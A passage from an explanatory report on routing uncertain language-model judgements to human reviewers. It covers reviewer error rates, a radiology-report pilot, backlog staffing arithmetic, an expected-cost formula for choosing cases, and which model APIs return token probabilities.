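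In the earlier example, where one error counts as much as five reviews, a perfect reviewer of the 200 answers in the middle group saved the equivalent of 300 reviews by doing 200. A reviewer who is wrong on 5% of the answers leaves 10 errors, so the saving falls to 250. At 10%, the reviewer leaves 20 errors and the saving falls to 200, which equals the number of reviews done.

Operators have to estimate h from the deferred cases themselves. These are often ambiguous, so a reviewer who is wrong on 5% of all cases may be wrong on a much larger share of them. Operators can estimate h by having a panel of experts independently judge a random sample of deferred cases that reviewers have already decided.

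Measurements of this kind are rare. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a pilot in which people answered the deferred cases. A language model read spinal scan reports and judged whether each showed certain kinds of narrowing. A small classifier then deferred the 30 most uncertain of 540 judgements, using the model's internal state rather than its token probabilities. The reviewers were 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders.

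Each participant answered first. If the answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the model's view, with the main reason for and against it, and could then keep or change the answer. All 20 participants were more accurate after seeing this guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They also responded differently to the guidance depending on whether the model was right, which suggests that they didn't simply defer to it.

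Having participants answer first gives some protection against anchoring, the tendency to stick close to a suggestion already seen. But when a participant and the model made the same mistake, no guidance appeared and the mistake went uncorrected. The pilot's results also don't show how much of the effect came from the model's reasons and how much from learning that the model disagreed and getting a second chance. Specialists might gain less than these participants.

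### When the queue is full

None of these studies measured how a backlog affects reviewers, but the moderation test shows that the workload is hard to predict. When Bachar and colleagues deferred videos by token probability alone, the share sent to people ranged from 2% to 54%, depending on the language model. A platform with 10,000 videos a day would have between 200 and 5,400 to review. At two minutes each, one person can review 210 in seven hours, so the platform would need between 1 and 26 reviewers.

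If more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, the backlog grows every day. One solution is to fix the number of reviews instead of the threshold, as dela Cruz and colleagues did with their 20%. The operator then has to decide whether the remaining doubtful cases wait or go ahead without review.

With a fixed number of reviews, the lowest score is not always the best choice. Reviewing a case reduces the expected cost of errors by:

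(1 − p − h) × e

If a reviewer is wrong on 5% of cases, reviewing a case with a 10% chance of a $100 error reduces the expected loss by (0.10 − 0.05) × 100 = $5. Reviewing a case with a 40% chance of a $10 error reduces it by only $3.50, although that case has a much lower confidence score. If reviewers make more mistakes when they hurry, their error rate h rises and each review prevents fewer errors. When an error costs five times as much as a review, an increase in h from 5% to 15% would lower the best threshold from 0.75 to 0.65.

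### Which services return the probabilities

A gate based on token probabilities doesn't work with Claude, Gemini 3.x or GPT-6 Astra, because they don't return them. Operators who import their own models into Amazon's Bedrock service can get token probabilities, according to AWS's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock*. Liu and Du avoided the problem by running open models on a desktop computer.

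Services that do return probabilities may return them for only the most probable tokens. OpenAI's guide describes a limit of five alternatives per token. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, puts the limit at 20, out of a vocabulary of more than 200,000. This rarely matters for a yes-or-no decision, because a missing option can't be more probable than the least probable one shown. It matters more for a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the whole vocabulary.

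Decoding settings can also make a confidence score unavailable. Kumaran and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities from a hosted DeepSeek model under greedy decoding, so they used random sampling instead. An operator in that position would have to accept some random variation in the answers to get a score.

The moderation test used older language models that still returned probabilities, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An operator who prefers a newer model that doesn't return them could train a gate on the model's stated confidence and reasons for uncertainty, but the gate would lack the probabilities, which helped most on the moderation texts.
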